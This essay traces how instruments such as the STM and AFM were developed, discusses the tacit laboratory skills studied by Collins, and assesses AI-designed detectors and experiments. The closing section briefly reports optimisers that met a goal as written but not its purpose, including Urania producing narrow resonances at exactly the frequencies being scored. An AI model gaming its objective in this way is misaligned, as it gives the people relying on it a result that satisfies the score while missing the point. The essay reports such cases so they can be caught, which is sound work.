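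The same formula explains the sideways resolution. Suppose the end of the tip is a smooth ball of radius R. At a sideways distance x from its lowest point, the ball is x²/2R further from the surface. If R is 1,000 Å, the current density falls to about a third at 30 Å, so most of the current flows through a patch about 60 Å wide. Real tips are rough, which gives them much finer resolution. Binnig and Rohrer (1986) estimate in their Nobel lecture, *Scanning Tunneling Microscopy*, that a second point set back by two atoms carries about a millionth of the current. Nearly all the current therefore flows through the atom that sticks out furthest, and nobody has to put that atom there deliberately.

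### Building it at IBM

*Crafting the Tools of Knowledge* (Mody, 2004), a history of the STM and its relatives, traces the project to a superconducting computer that IBM was developing. Pinholes in the computer's thin insulating films were causing trouble, and Heinrich Rohrer hired Gerd Binnig in 1978 to study such films. They wanted to measure the electrical properties of a spot less than 100 Å across. After a couple of weeks, they realised that moving the probe around would give them a microscope. Christoph Gerber joined them almost at once, and Edi Weibel about a year later.

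Vibration was the worst problem, because the tip hits the surface if the two move relative to each other by more than the gap. A soft suspension and a stiff microscope both help. A suspension with a natural frequency f₁ passes on only about (f₁/f)² of a faster vibration of frequency f. A microscope with a much higher natural frequency f₂ moves almost as one piece, so the gap changes by only about (f/f₂)² of what remains. Multiplying the two gives

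change in gap ≈ movement of the floor × (f₁/f₂)².

With f₁ at 2 hertz and f₂ at 2,000 hertz, a floor movement of 1,000 Å changes the gap by 0.001 Å. Airborne noise needs separate treatment.

The team first spent a year building and testing a machine for very low temperatures and ultra-high vacuum, with an elaborate suspension of magnets floating above superconducting lead. They never used it because it was too complicated. They replaced it with a glass vacuum vessel, lots of Scotch tape and a cruder version of the floating magnets, which used about 20 litres of liquid helium an hour. On the night of 16 March 1981, they finally saw the current change exponentially with the gap.

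The slope of that curve implied a barrier of barely 1 electronvolt, which suggested the electrons were crossing a layer of dirt instead of a vacuum. The team then found that its ceramics moved only half as far as the manufacturers had stated. Halving the distances doubles the slope, and the barrier height is proportional to the square of the slope, so the corrected barrier was more than 4 electronvolts, about right for a vacuum.

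Three months later the team had images of steps one atom high. A trial with the microscope hanging from a rubber band suggested that the floating magnets were unnecessary, so the team replaced them with two stages of springs. Gerber later made an STM only a few centimetres across, to fit inside an electron microscope, and found that for vibration isolation it needed only a stack of metal plates separated by pieces of rubber. This was enough because shrinking a microscope tenfold in every direction raises f₂ about tenfold, and by the formula f₁ can then be ten times higher too.

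### The silicon 7×7 surface

Atoms on one face of a silicon crystal rearrange into a pattern called the 7×7, which repeats every seven atomic spacings in each direction. Physicists knew the size of the repeating unit from diffraction experiments, but after about 25 years they still disagreed about where its atoms were.

Binnig and Rohrer's first attempt to see the pattern failed because they couldn't prepare the surface properly. In 1982 they resolved rows of atoms on gold, but hardly anyone was interested. That autumn they returned to silicon. On the advice of Franz Himpsel, a surface scientist, they stopped bombarding it with ions to clean it, and the pattern appeared immediately. Each unit had 12 bumps, with a deep hole at each corner. The image, published in 1983, ruled out all the existing models, though one came close to matching it.

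It was convincing partly because the size of the unit was already known, and partly because a faulty microscope would be unlikely to produce such an intricate pattern. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1986) awarded half of that year's Nobel Prize in Physics to Binnig and Rohrer and the other half to Ernst Ruska, who designed the first electron microscope.

### Why the Topografiner stopped

Young's Topografiner also had a sharp tip, piezoelectric ceramics and a feedback circuit. But it held the tip further from the surface and used a higher voltage to pull electrons out of the tip. According to *The Topografiner*, a history from NIST, the Bureau's successor, it could resolve about 30 Å vertically and 4,000 Å horizontally. The Bureau approved the project in 1969 and ended it in July 1971.

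NIST's accounts differ on what the Topografiner lacked technically. *Scanning Tunneling Microscope Introduction* cites vibration, while the longer history attributes the problem mainly to the amplifier. Young's circuit responded in proportion to the current. If the tip drifted 2 Å too close, the current rose almost eightyfold, and the circuit overcorrected and became unstable. With a logarithmic amplifier, each angstrom of movement would have changed the signal by the same amount. Young had diagnosed the problem, and a better circuit was on his list when the project ended. That circuit might have been enough to produce images by tunneling. Seeing atoms would also have required less vibration, because the Topografiner's noise was 3 Å at best, more than the height of most atomic bumps.

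The American Physical Society attributes the success at IBM largely to exceptionally precise mechanical design. That was true of the early machines, but the arrangement that eventually spread was made of metal plates and rubber, and the Bureau could probably have built it in 1971.

Patience seems to have mattered more. Young had two years and, for much of that time, one technician. After two years, the IBM team had not yet measured a clear tunneling current either. Mody describes how Rohrer gave Binnig other tasks on which he could show progress, so that the STM work could continue in the background. That work continued even after IBM cancelled its superconducting computer in 1983. At the Bureau, Congress was pressing managers about a backlog of calibrations for industry, and Young was promoted to run a division.

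Patience was harder to justify at the Bureau because Young wanted to measure the roughness of industrial surfaces, which existing instruments already did about as well. He hoped for a sideways resolution of 200 Å at best, and nobody at the time expected to see atoms. Binnig and Rohrer think he would probably have arrived at the STM if he had combined tunneling with scanning, even only in thought, and estimated the resolution. The rough estimate above gives 60 Å for a smooth tip, which would have been a much better argument for continuing.

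Ending the project also discouraged others. A tunneling expert at Ford told Mody he had assumed that if the Bureau couldn't get further with all its resources, he couldn't either. The IBM team wasn't discouraged because it didn't know about the Topografiner for roughly its first two years. Binnig and Rohrer say they had settled on the basic design before they read about Young's work, although IBM's website says they built on it.

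### From disbelief to 600 machines

For about two years after the silicon image, no other laboratory could see atoms with an STM. Binnig and Rohrer heard that scientists were betting cases of champagne that the images were computer simulations. In late 1984, representatives of nine groups met in a hotel room in Cancún, and only the Zurich group had atomic resolution.

Several others succeeded within months. Randall Feenstra at IBM in New York State was the first, about two and a half years after he saw the instrument in Zurich. In March 1985, Jene Golovchenko of Bell Labs showed a meeting of physicists such clear images of germanium on silicon that the doubts largely ended. According to Mody, visiting Zurich didn't make much difference to how quickly groups succeeded, and he thinks experience in preparing surfaces mattered at least as much.

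The STM spread faster once it no longer needed a vacuum. Paul Hansma's group in Santa Barbara found that tunneling also worked in air. Without a vacuum chamber to open, pump out and bake, researchers could modify a microscope in minutes instead of weeks. In 1986 Doug Smith, a Stanford graduate student, began selling simple STMs, and he sold perhaps a dozen for about $5,000 each, without most of the electronics.

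Virgil Elings, a physicist in Santa Barbara, built a scanning tunneling microscope (STM) with his son for a high school science fair. It came third out of three because the judges were sure that nobody could see atoms. His company, Digital Instruments, started selling STMs in 1987, and by 1990 it estimated that there were about 600 in the world, more than half of which it had made. That count is a poor guide to how many discoveries the microscopes led to. Elings called the early trade "the toy business" because customers could do little with their microscopes except admire the atoms in graphite.

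### The atomic force microscope

The STM works only on materials that conduct electricity. In July 1985 Binnig, Gerber and Calvin Quate of Stanford discussed how to see biological material without destroying it, as recounted by Ghose, in *Atomic Force Microscope, circa 1985*. Their solution, published in 1986, was the atomic force microscope (AFM), which detects the force between a tip and the surface. The tip sits on a flexible strip, and the force is

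F = kx,

where k is the strip's stiffness and x is how far it bends. With a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, a bend of 0.01 Å corresponds to a trillionth of a newton. The first AFM used an STM to measure the bending.

The AFM's inventors needed only about a year because they already had the ceramics, the feedback circuits and a sensor. Turning the microscope into a product took longer. Hansma's group made seven versions that worked when students used them before Elings was willing to sell one. Customers also needed a supply of identical strips, which Quate's group learned to make with the methods used for computer chips. By 2004 AFMs dominated the field.

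### The features of a fast project

The STM project needed few people and affordable parts, each test took hours, and a good result was unmistakable. Comparing PCR, which was developed quickly, with nanopore sequencing, which was developed slowly, shows how much each of these features matters.

| | STM | PCR | Nanopore sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People behind the first success | 4 | 2 | A handful |
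| Main parts | Ceramics, metal tips, electronics | Enzyme and primers | Bacterial protein, recording equipment |
| Time for one test | Hours, but weeks if someone opened the vacuum chamber | Hours | Minutes to hours |
| Was a good result obvious? | Yes for silicon, no for DNA | Not at first | Yes for DNA passing through, no for its sequence |
| Time from the idea until outsiders could get a machine | About 8 years | 4.5 years | 25 years |

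PCR had the first three features but not the fourth, an unmistakable result. Its early results with human DNA were smears that even colleagues doubted, yet it took less time to develop than the STM. An unmistakable result therefore seems to matter more for persuading other people than for getting an instrument to work.

Whether a result is unmistakable also depends on the sample. Around 1990 several groups published STM images of DNA, and researchers disputed whether they were real, partly because flaws in the graphite underneath can look like DNA. The dispute ended with researchers almost completely stopping their use of the STM for biology. They could still make images quickly and cheaply, but had no easy way to tell which ones were real.

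Nanopore sequencing is a more serious counterexample to the list, because it started with much the same advantages as the STM and still took 25 years. Much of the work remained after DNA first went through a pore. By contrast, after the IBM team measured its first tunneling current, it mainly had to reduce vibration, sharpen its tips and prepare cleaner surfaces, and could start on all of these immediately. The list should therefore also include the number of obstacles left after the first success, although this is the hardest feature to judge in advance.

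Quick bench testing also cannot make up for size when a measurement needs a large instrument. In 1985 Binnig next hoped to detect gravitational waves with a small sensor based on STM technology. He returned to the idea occasionally until the early 1990s but never gave it much time, so its failure is weak evidence about his methods. The first detection eventually required LIGO's 4-kilometre arms.

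## Allowing for skill that is not written down

Other laboratories took about two years to match the IBM team's image of silicon, although anyone could read its papers. Among other things, they seem to have lacked *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. Planners can easily leave it out of a schedule because it never appears on a list of parts. The need to learn it mostly lengthens calibration and adoption.

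### From Polanyi to Collins

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea and developed it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). For example, most cyclists can't say how they keep their balance, and a beginner who memorised the physics would still fall off.

The British sociologist Harry Collins turned tacit knowledge into something people could study, by following scientists who were trying to copy each other's apparatus. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divided it into three kinds:

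- **Relational:** people could write it down but haven't, because they want to keep it secret or don't realise that others need it.
- **Somatic:** it is a skill of the body, such as a steady hand.
- **Collective:** it belongs to a community, as a language does, and people learn it by spending time there.

The difference matters to a planner because better instructions can supply only relational tacit knowledge. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book, reports that craft knowledge that does not transfer between laboratories is an example of collective tacit knowledge. But much of what was missing in Collins's two best-known cases looks relational.

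### Copying the TEA laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. An electric discharge powers this kind of laser, and in dense gas the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. The laboratory made each pulse too short for an arc to form. The device became known as the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric".

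For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and at five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. After the Canadians built the first one, the other laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired people who had worked at one. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

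In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what a visit could reveal. A circuit diagram shows a capacitor joined to an electrode by a line, and a builder working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. A visitor to a working laser would see a metal frame holding it close to the electrode. The distance matters because

duration of the pulse ∝ √(LC),

where C is the capacitance and L the inductance, which grows with the length of the wire. Quadrupling L doubles the duration, which gives an arc more time to form.

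The experts couldn't have listed such details, because they didn't know which ones mattered. One laboratory gave others the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A British group found the machining impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

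Some details were missing because scientists were competing. One said to Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The study therefore leaves open whether someone could have written adequate instructions. A later article did give scale drawings, part numbers and directions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that tried to follow it first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances. Collins published before he knew whether the laboratory had succeeded.

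Collins found the British laboratories by asking each one for the names of others, so he could have missed a group that had worked alone from the papers. To look for such groups, he sent a questionnaire to every British physics department and checked grant applications and citations, but he found none.

### Twenty years to repeat a sapphire measurement

Sapphire rings like a bell when struck, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing fades:

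Q = π f τ,

where f is the frequency and τ the time the vibration takes to fall to 37% of its starting size. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q because they add less noise. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million. At the 40,000 vibrations per second typical of these crystals, that means a τ of about 53 minutes.

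Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, recounts that about 20 years passed before anyone in the West matched the Russian results. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth had never measured a Q above about 50 million. In summer 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the group tried 20 arrangements with it in three weeks but reached only 20 million. Checkhov then checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned with another in June 1999, and after a week of long days the group measured a Q above 100 million.

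The visits changed how the Glasgow group worked in several ways:

- **Patience.** The group had tended to accept a value after a morning of similar readings. Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days.
- **Faster trials.** He halved the two and a half hours the group spent pumping air out of the chamber, since a rougher vacuum was good enough for most tests.
- **Suspension.** He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with it and drain its energy. He used fine silk where the group had used piano wire.
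- **Grease.** A little grease stopped the thread from rubbing against the crystal. Checkhov used lard, or ran the thread across his nose or behind his ear. Only some people's skin had suitable grease, so the notebook recorded whose the group had used.

Some of this was already in print. A 1985 book by Braginsky and two colleagues recommends a fatty film such as pork fat, and one of its diagrams shows a very short suspension. But a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic, and the book couldn't convey how much grease to use. Collins thinks none of the knowledge that passed between Moscow and Glasgow was the kind people can learn only by absorbing a language or culture, because the groups already shared one.

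The 20-year gap exaggerates the effect of tacit knowledge. Collins attributes only part of the delay to it. He also speaks of "some years of effort", so the Western groups were probably not trying the whole time. The Cold War also limited contact, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results. Once visits began, the Glasgow group needed about a year to succeed. An Australian group reported an independent success in July 1999, so a visit may not have been essential. But the Glasgow group had become convinced in Moscow that the results were real, and this kept it going through months of failure.

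### How to know that an instrument works

The Glasgow group could be fairly sure it had succeeded because nearly every mistake in this measurement lowers Q. Success is harder to confirm with other instruments. People test a detector by checking whether it gives the right results, but if nobody knows the right results, they need a working detector to find them. Collins calls this circle the *experimenters' regress*.

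| | Sign of success | Effect of most mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| TEA laser | A beam that could vaporise concrete | No beam |
| Sapphire measurement | A higher Q | A lower Q |
| Weber's bars | In dispute | A missed signal or a false one |

The American physicist Joseph Weber built the first gravitational-wave detectors from large aluminium bars, which should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Around 1970 he reported signals arriving at two separate bars at the same time. According to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, the signals came about 1,000 times as often as Einstein's theory suggested. Six other groups looked for them and found nothing.

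Collins argues that these failures did not by themselves refute Weber, because the critics' detectors might have been at fault. He and Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, point out in a joint chapter that other physicists criticised all but one of the six experiments. According to Cardiff University's summary of Collins's 1981 paper, most of the negative results were ambiguous until one critic, Richard Garwin, stated firmly in print that Weber was wrong and others followed.

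Franklin replies that calibration breaks the circle. The critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them with their own method of analysis but not with Weber's. Weber couldn't detect such pulses either. The critics had also tried his method on their own data and still found no waves. Other reasons to doubt Weber included a programming error that had created false coincidences.

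According to another summary from Cardiff University, Collins answers that Weber could have refused to accept the calibration, which assumes that an electrical pulse shakes a bar just as a gravitational wave would. Weber had suggested that a wave might release energy already stored in the metal. Ronald Drever's group tested this by feeding in pulses too weak to detect, and in two months found no sign that the bar amplified them. A determined defender could still have said that only real waves release the energy.

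Franklin's argument is the better guide to what physicists should have believed, because each way of rescuing Weber's result needed gravitational waves to have some special property for which there was no other evidence. But Collins is right that a calibration is only as good as the artificial signal's resemblance to the real one. The two now largely agree, and in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016) they describe their remaining differences as ordinary disagreements between historians over method and people's intentions.

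### Can AI pass on bench skills?

The best test so far of whether chatbots can teach beginners laboratory skills took place in summer 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The participants had eight weeks to work through a set of standard biology procedures without human help, and assessors did not know who had used AI.

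Only four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the main sequence of procedures, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference of one person is far too small to mean anything. The AI group got further on nearly all the intermediate steps. For a typical procedure, the researchers estimate that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial benefit.

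Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. One procedure depends on clean technique and judging samples by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Surprisingly, more than half of the internet group managed it without one. A good video and many attempts may therefore be enough to learn some skills that seem to need a teacher.

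Some of the trial's failures came from gaps in written rather than tacit knowledge. In one procedure, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial probably understates how much they can now help a beginner, but the improvement may be uneven. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test using real laboratory protocols, finds that models are better at drawing conclusions from evidence than at tasks that call for an expert's intuition about the best approach. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that AI helps novices more with computer analysis than with bench work. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, compares an AI-written protocol to a soufflé recipe in the hands of an inexperienced cook.

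An AI that watches the work could notice things a beginner wouldn't think to ask about. *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes smart glasses that send video of the bench to a model every 5 to 10 seconds. The model compares the video with the protocol, displays the next step and warns of errors. General-purpose models of the time scored only about 2 out of 5 for spotting mistakes in laboratory videos. A model the team trained on such videos detected errors with more than 90% accuracy. The test videos came from the same collections as the training videos, so the model might do worse in an unfamiliar laboratory.

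The team also recorded experts at work and used the recordings to coach junior scientists. In Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, Cong says that after a week of LabOS training, he couldn't tell juniors' results on one procedure from an expert's. That is encouraging, but Cong helped develop the system, and the article mentions no comparison with juniors who spent the week with a human teacher. Stanford University still lists the technology as a laboratory prototype.

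Checking work against a protocol helps most when somebody already knows the right way to do it. With a new instrument, the protocol may leave out the grease or specify needless precision. Recordings could still help, because a model could compare hundreds of successful and failed runs and pick out a difference nobody had noticed. It would need the right sensors, since a camera can't measure inductance or the tightness of a clamp. The scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) doubted that AI could match this kind of sensory skill, but wanted it to help them remember things and to watch equipment, for example by warning them if an incubator was left open.

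A machine can also learn some skills from a person who knows how to demonstrate them, and then reuse them. In *BioAgent* (2026), people spent 360 minutes teaching a laboratory agent its first task but only 114 minutes on its second, because 17 of the 24 skills the second task needed carried over unchanged.

### What to put in the plan

A planner should first find out who has already made the instrument work. Someone who knows all the specifications but has never built one doesn't count. Anyone who had built the simplest TEA laser could build another in a few days, while newcomers could lose months. If nobody has made the instrument work, the closest substitute is a person who has built something with the same difficult part.

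The next question is whether that person can visit, and for how long. The Glasgow group needed three visits of about a week each, spread over a year, to succeed, so one may not be enough. The visitor should bring a sample whose correct result is certain. The group lost three weeks because of the wrong crystal, and might have given up on the project if it had trusted Checkhov less.

It also matters how soon a failure shows. Collins suggests that scientists publish how many attempts a measurement took at first and how many it takes now. In his invented example, an experienced team needs about seven runs of two hours each. If every run had an independent one-in-seven chance of success, the chance of failing n times in a row would be

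(6/7)ⁿ.

The chance that even the experienced team would fail every time falls below 5% only after 20 runs. Twenty runs take a working week if each lasts two hours, but 20 months if each lasts a month. A beginner who gives up after five failures has learned very little, since the experienced team would fail five times in a row almost half the time.

The formula is too optimistic for a group that keeps making the same unnoticed mistake, because the group's failures are not independent and more attempts won't help. If the group has failed far more often than an experienced team would expect, it is time to call someone who has done it before.

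The allowance for unwritten skill can shrink once a manufacturer builds that skill into the product, as Cetus and Perkin-Elmer did with their PCR machine.

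## Judging instruments designed by AI

No one has experience getting a newly designed instrument to work, and if a computer program designed it, there may be no one who can explain it either. Anyone judging the design has to start with how the program found it and what the simulation left out.

Most examples so far come from physics. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, suggest that this is because the approach can work wherever there is a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined goal. The search for PCR conditions at Cetus had a huge number of possible designs and a well-defined goal, but nobody in 1984 could simulate how primers, enzyme and magnesium would behave together, so the team had to find out by experiment.

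### From tuning to new layouts

Engineers have long used computers to tune designs people had already laid out, for instance by finding the best reflectivity for each mirror. Adrien (2026) explains in *L’IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues* that newer programs also choose which parts to use and how to connect them.

Mario Krenn began using a computer to design experiments as a student in Vienna, when his group couldn't find an arrangement of its equipment that would show the quantum effects it wanted. According to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, he described the components mathematically, spent a few hours writing a program to search for combinations, and found a proposed solution the next day. Scientific American reports that Krenn thought one result from his program, MELVIN, was a bug, but it was a type of arrangement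 that physicists had devised in the early 1990s.

MELVIN put parts together like building blocks, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Later programs avoid trying them one by one:

1. Describe each component by a few numbers, such as the fraction of light that a mirror lets through.
2. Put many components into one general layout that contains a large number of possible designs.
3. Simulate the layout and give it a score.
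4. Adjust all the numbers slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeat.
5. Remove the parts that make no difference.

The second step works because a mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror. By changing one number smoothly, the program can remove a mirror and so move from one layout to another. The third step usually takes the most computation. The German science news service idw reports that a search has to run the simulator millions of times.

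### Urania's gravitational-wave detectors

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used this method in a program called Urania to look for better versions of LIGO. They described the work in a 2023 preprint, and Physical Review X published it in 2025.

They first estimated how many layouts exist. A beamsplitter is a partly reflecting mirror that sends light in two directions. With one laser, n beamsplitters and m ordinary mirrors,

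arrangements = 2ⁿ × [1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1)] × C(3n + m, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The first factor is there because each beamsplitter can face two ways, the second counts the places to put the beamsplitters, and the third counts the places to put the mirrors. Two beamsplitters and one mirror give 4 × 3 × 7 = 84 arrangements. Allowing for every mix of parts and for two detectors, three parts give 3,420 layouts, five give 2.6 million and eight give more than a billion.

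Urania's general layout is a square grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter or a one-way device for light surrounded by four mirrors. A grid of three by three cells has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and one of five by five has 463. The program tries to minimise

Σ log S(f) + penalties,

where S(f) is the detector's noise at frequency f divided by its response to a gravitational wave of that frequency. The penalties rule out designs that send too much light through a mirror or into the final sensor. The sum covers 100 frequencies. With fewer, the program produced detectors with narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies being scored, which would have been of little use in between.

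The program ran 1,000 searches in parallel, starting mostly from the better designs in a shared pool and adding small random changes. This took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor. The designs improved in sudden jumps, with long periods of little change between them.

The team compared its designs with Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors. To make the comparison fair, they also tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each frequency band. If a design still beats Voyager, the advantage should come from the design's layout.

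| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Designs that beat the tuned Voyager | Largest gain over the tuned Voyager | Largest gain over the original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

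Krenn and colleagues give the total as 50, but the counts for the four bands add up to 59, and so does one of their figures. They published all the designs in an online collection.

The largest gains apply only at some frequencies. Averaged over the band, the best supernova design is 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, and the best neutron star design is 4.1 times as sensitive. The volume of space a detector can search grows as the cube of its sensitivity, so the neutron star design would detect nearly 70 times as many mergers. In the lowest band, much of the improvement seems to have come from tuning, since the gain is 9.5 times over the original Voyager but only 2.2 times over the tuned one.

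### Adhikari's estimate for LIGO

Rana Adhikari, who led the team that optimised LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s, has made a much more modest claim. He estimates that the detectors would have been "something like 10 or 15% better" all along if LIGO's builders had thought of one of the AI's designs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes the design, which adds a three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the sensor. Adhikari's team needed months to understand it, and concluded that it probably used a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had pursued experimentally.

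The published gains compare whole new layouts with a detector that nobody has built, at the frequencies where the layouts do best, whereas Adhikari estimated how much one idea would have improved an existing detector, LIGO. His estimated gain of 10 to 15% would still have let LIGO search 33 to 52% more space, though Quanta Magazine doesn't give the calculation behind his estimate.

### An entanglement experiment built in Nanjing

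A tabletop experiment provides the best evidence that such designs can work outside a simulator. Two particles are entangled if they share a single quantum state, so that measuring one immediately tells you something about the other. In the early 1990s Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed a way to entangle particles that had never interacted. They would start with two entangled pairs of photons, A with B and C with D. Detecting B and C together in a particular way would then leave A and D entangled.

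In 2021 Krenn's group began designing experiments with PyTheus, a program that represents an experiment as a network of points and lines. In Krenn's slides, each point is a path that a photon can take, and each line is a pair of photons. PyTheus starts from a network that covers all possible experiments of a given size, calculates how far the network's output is from the desired quantum state, and adjusts the lines until the difference disappears.

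When Sören Arlt, a student in the group, used the program to look for the best way to entangle particles that had never met, the result looked nothing like Zeilinger's design. Krenn was convinced it was wrong. The program had used an effect from another area, interference between several photons, and its setup was simpler than Zeilinger's. The group checked the design mathematically. In December 2024, Xiao-Song Ma's team at Nanjing University reported that it had built the experiment and that the design worked.

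This is stronger evidence than any of Urania's gains, because a separate team tested the design with real light. It is also a much easier case, since the experiment fits on a table and either produces the entanglement or doesn't.

*Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review in *Nature*, covers the wider field, including quantum optics, particle detectors, neutrino antennas and gravitational-wave detectors, according to Adrien's summary. In several of the studies, the AI designs matched or beat those of specialists, and laboratories have since built some of the AI designs.

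### Language models as designers

Urania and PyTheus are optimisers that work only from the equations people give them, while language models also draw on what they learned from the physics literature. In *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design*, Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on two deliberately simplified detectors: a calorimeter, which absorbs a particle to measure its energy, and a magnetic spectrometer, which measures a particle's momentum from how much a magnet bends its path.

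The task was to choose the types and positions of the sensors within a fixed budget. In each round, a model received the rules and the best designs so far, then proposed a new one. A separate program corrected any rule violations before the simulator scored the design. After 350 rounds, the team compared the results with those of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the scores by trial and error.

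Each score depends on how far a design misses fixed targets, such as an error of 18% for one type of particle at a certain energy. The table shows the sum of these shortfalls in percentage points, so lower is better and zero means the design met every target.

| Designer | Calorimeter | Spectrometer |
|---|---|---|
| None (evenly spaced sensors) | 15.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.5 | 2.3 |
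| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro plus an optimiser | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B plus an optimiser | 57.0 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The best language models alone closed about three quarters of the gap between evenly spaced sensors and sensors placed by reinforcement learning on the calorimeter, and four fifths on the spectrometer. Adding an ordinary optimiser, which could only shift the sensors along the detector, closed nearly all of the gap in the best cases. The models date from 2025, so newer ones might need less help.

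The 57.0 is odd. That calorimeter was excellent for electrons and photons but extremely poor for the other type of particle. By the published formula it scores far worse than evenly spaced sensors, so the optimiser should not have kept it. Zoccheddu and colleagues capped the score for extremely poor results, which may be why it did.

idw quotes Krenn as saying that computer solutions often took days or weeks to understand, "if we understood them at all." To make the designs clearer, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-designing quantum experiments with language models*, trained a language model to write short Python programs instead of single designs. Each program generates setups for a family of similar tasks, including larger ones, and a physicist can read it to see which structures repeat. Gragera Garcés (2026), in *Meta-design*, reports that several of the results produced the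 intended quantum states, some through previously unknown constructions. The larger tasks also test the program, because one that fits the small cases by luck will probably fail on them.

Hill and Ryoo (2026) went further and let an AI agent, GRACE, do the whole study. GRACE reads a request or a published paper, builds a simulation, chooses what to vary and writes a report. When asked for a calorimeter for electrons, it compared three crystals and ranked lead tungstate best. It then found that a block divided into towers pointing at the particles' source did better than a single block. Hill and Ryoo note that CMS, one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, uses the same material and shape. But the request had mentioned that CMS uses them, so the agreement is weak evidence that GRACE can design anything on its own.

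The size of the improvement is doubtful too. The paper reports that the towers cut the average error by 38.7%, from 2.26% to 1.38%. But the single block's errors at the three energies tested were 3.30%, 1.49% and 0.95%, which average 1.91%, so the improvement was about 28%. At the highest energy, the towers had a larger error than the single block, 1.31% compared with 0.95%.

GRACE's second task was to tell muons, which pass through iron easily, from pions, which mostly don't. It finished in 2.6 hours and found that using 50% more iron improved the rejection of pions 7.4-fold but made the measurement of the muons less precise. One reported result looks like a mistake. When the muons' energy rose tenfold, the energy they left in the same detector also rose exactly tenfold, from 62.29 to 622.90 megaelectronvolts. Muons crossing the same thickness of material should lose nearly the same amount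 at both energies. GRACE's module for comparing results with textbook physics evidently didn't catch this.

### What to check before building

An optimiser will exploit whatever the simulator gets wrong or leaves out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of AI surprising its developers, many of them about programs that met a goal as written but not its purpose. Urania's resonances at the scored frequencies are a harmless example because the team noticed them.

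Noise that a comparison leaves out is harder to spot. Urania's main comparisons include quantum noise and the lasers' own noise but not the thermal vibration of the mirror coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated this vibration for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities. They reran the optimisation with a minimum cavity length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres, because a longer cavity allows a wider beam on each mirror, which reduces the noise. Even so, the all-purpose design needs better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies, where it has most of its advantage.

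As a rough example, suppose thermal and quantum noise each have size 1 in the old detector, giving a combined noise of √2, or 1.41. Cutting the quantum noise to 1/4.2 lowers the total to √(1 + 0.057), or 1.03. The detector becomes only about 1.4 times as sensitive, not 4.2 times. Some designs in the online collection beat Voyager even with thermal noise and ground vibration included, and a builder should look at those first.

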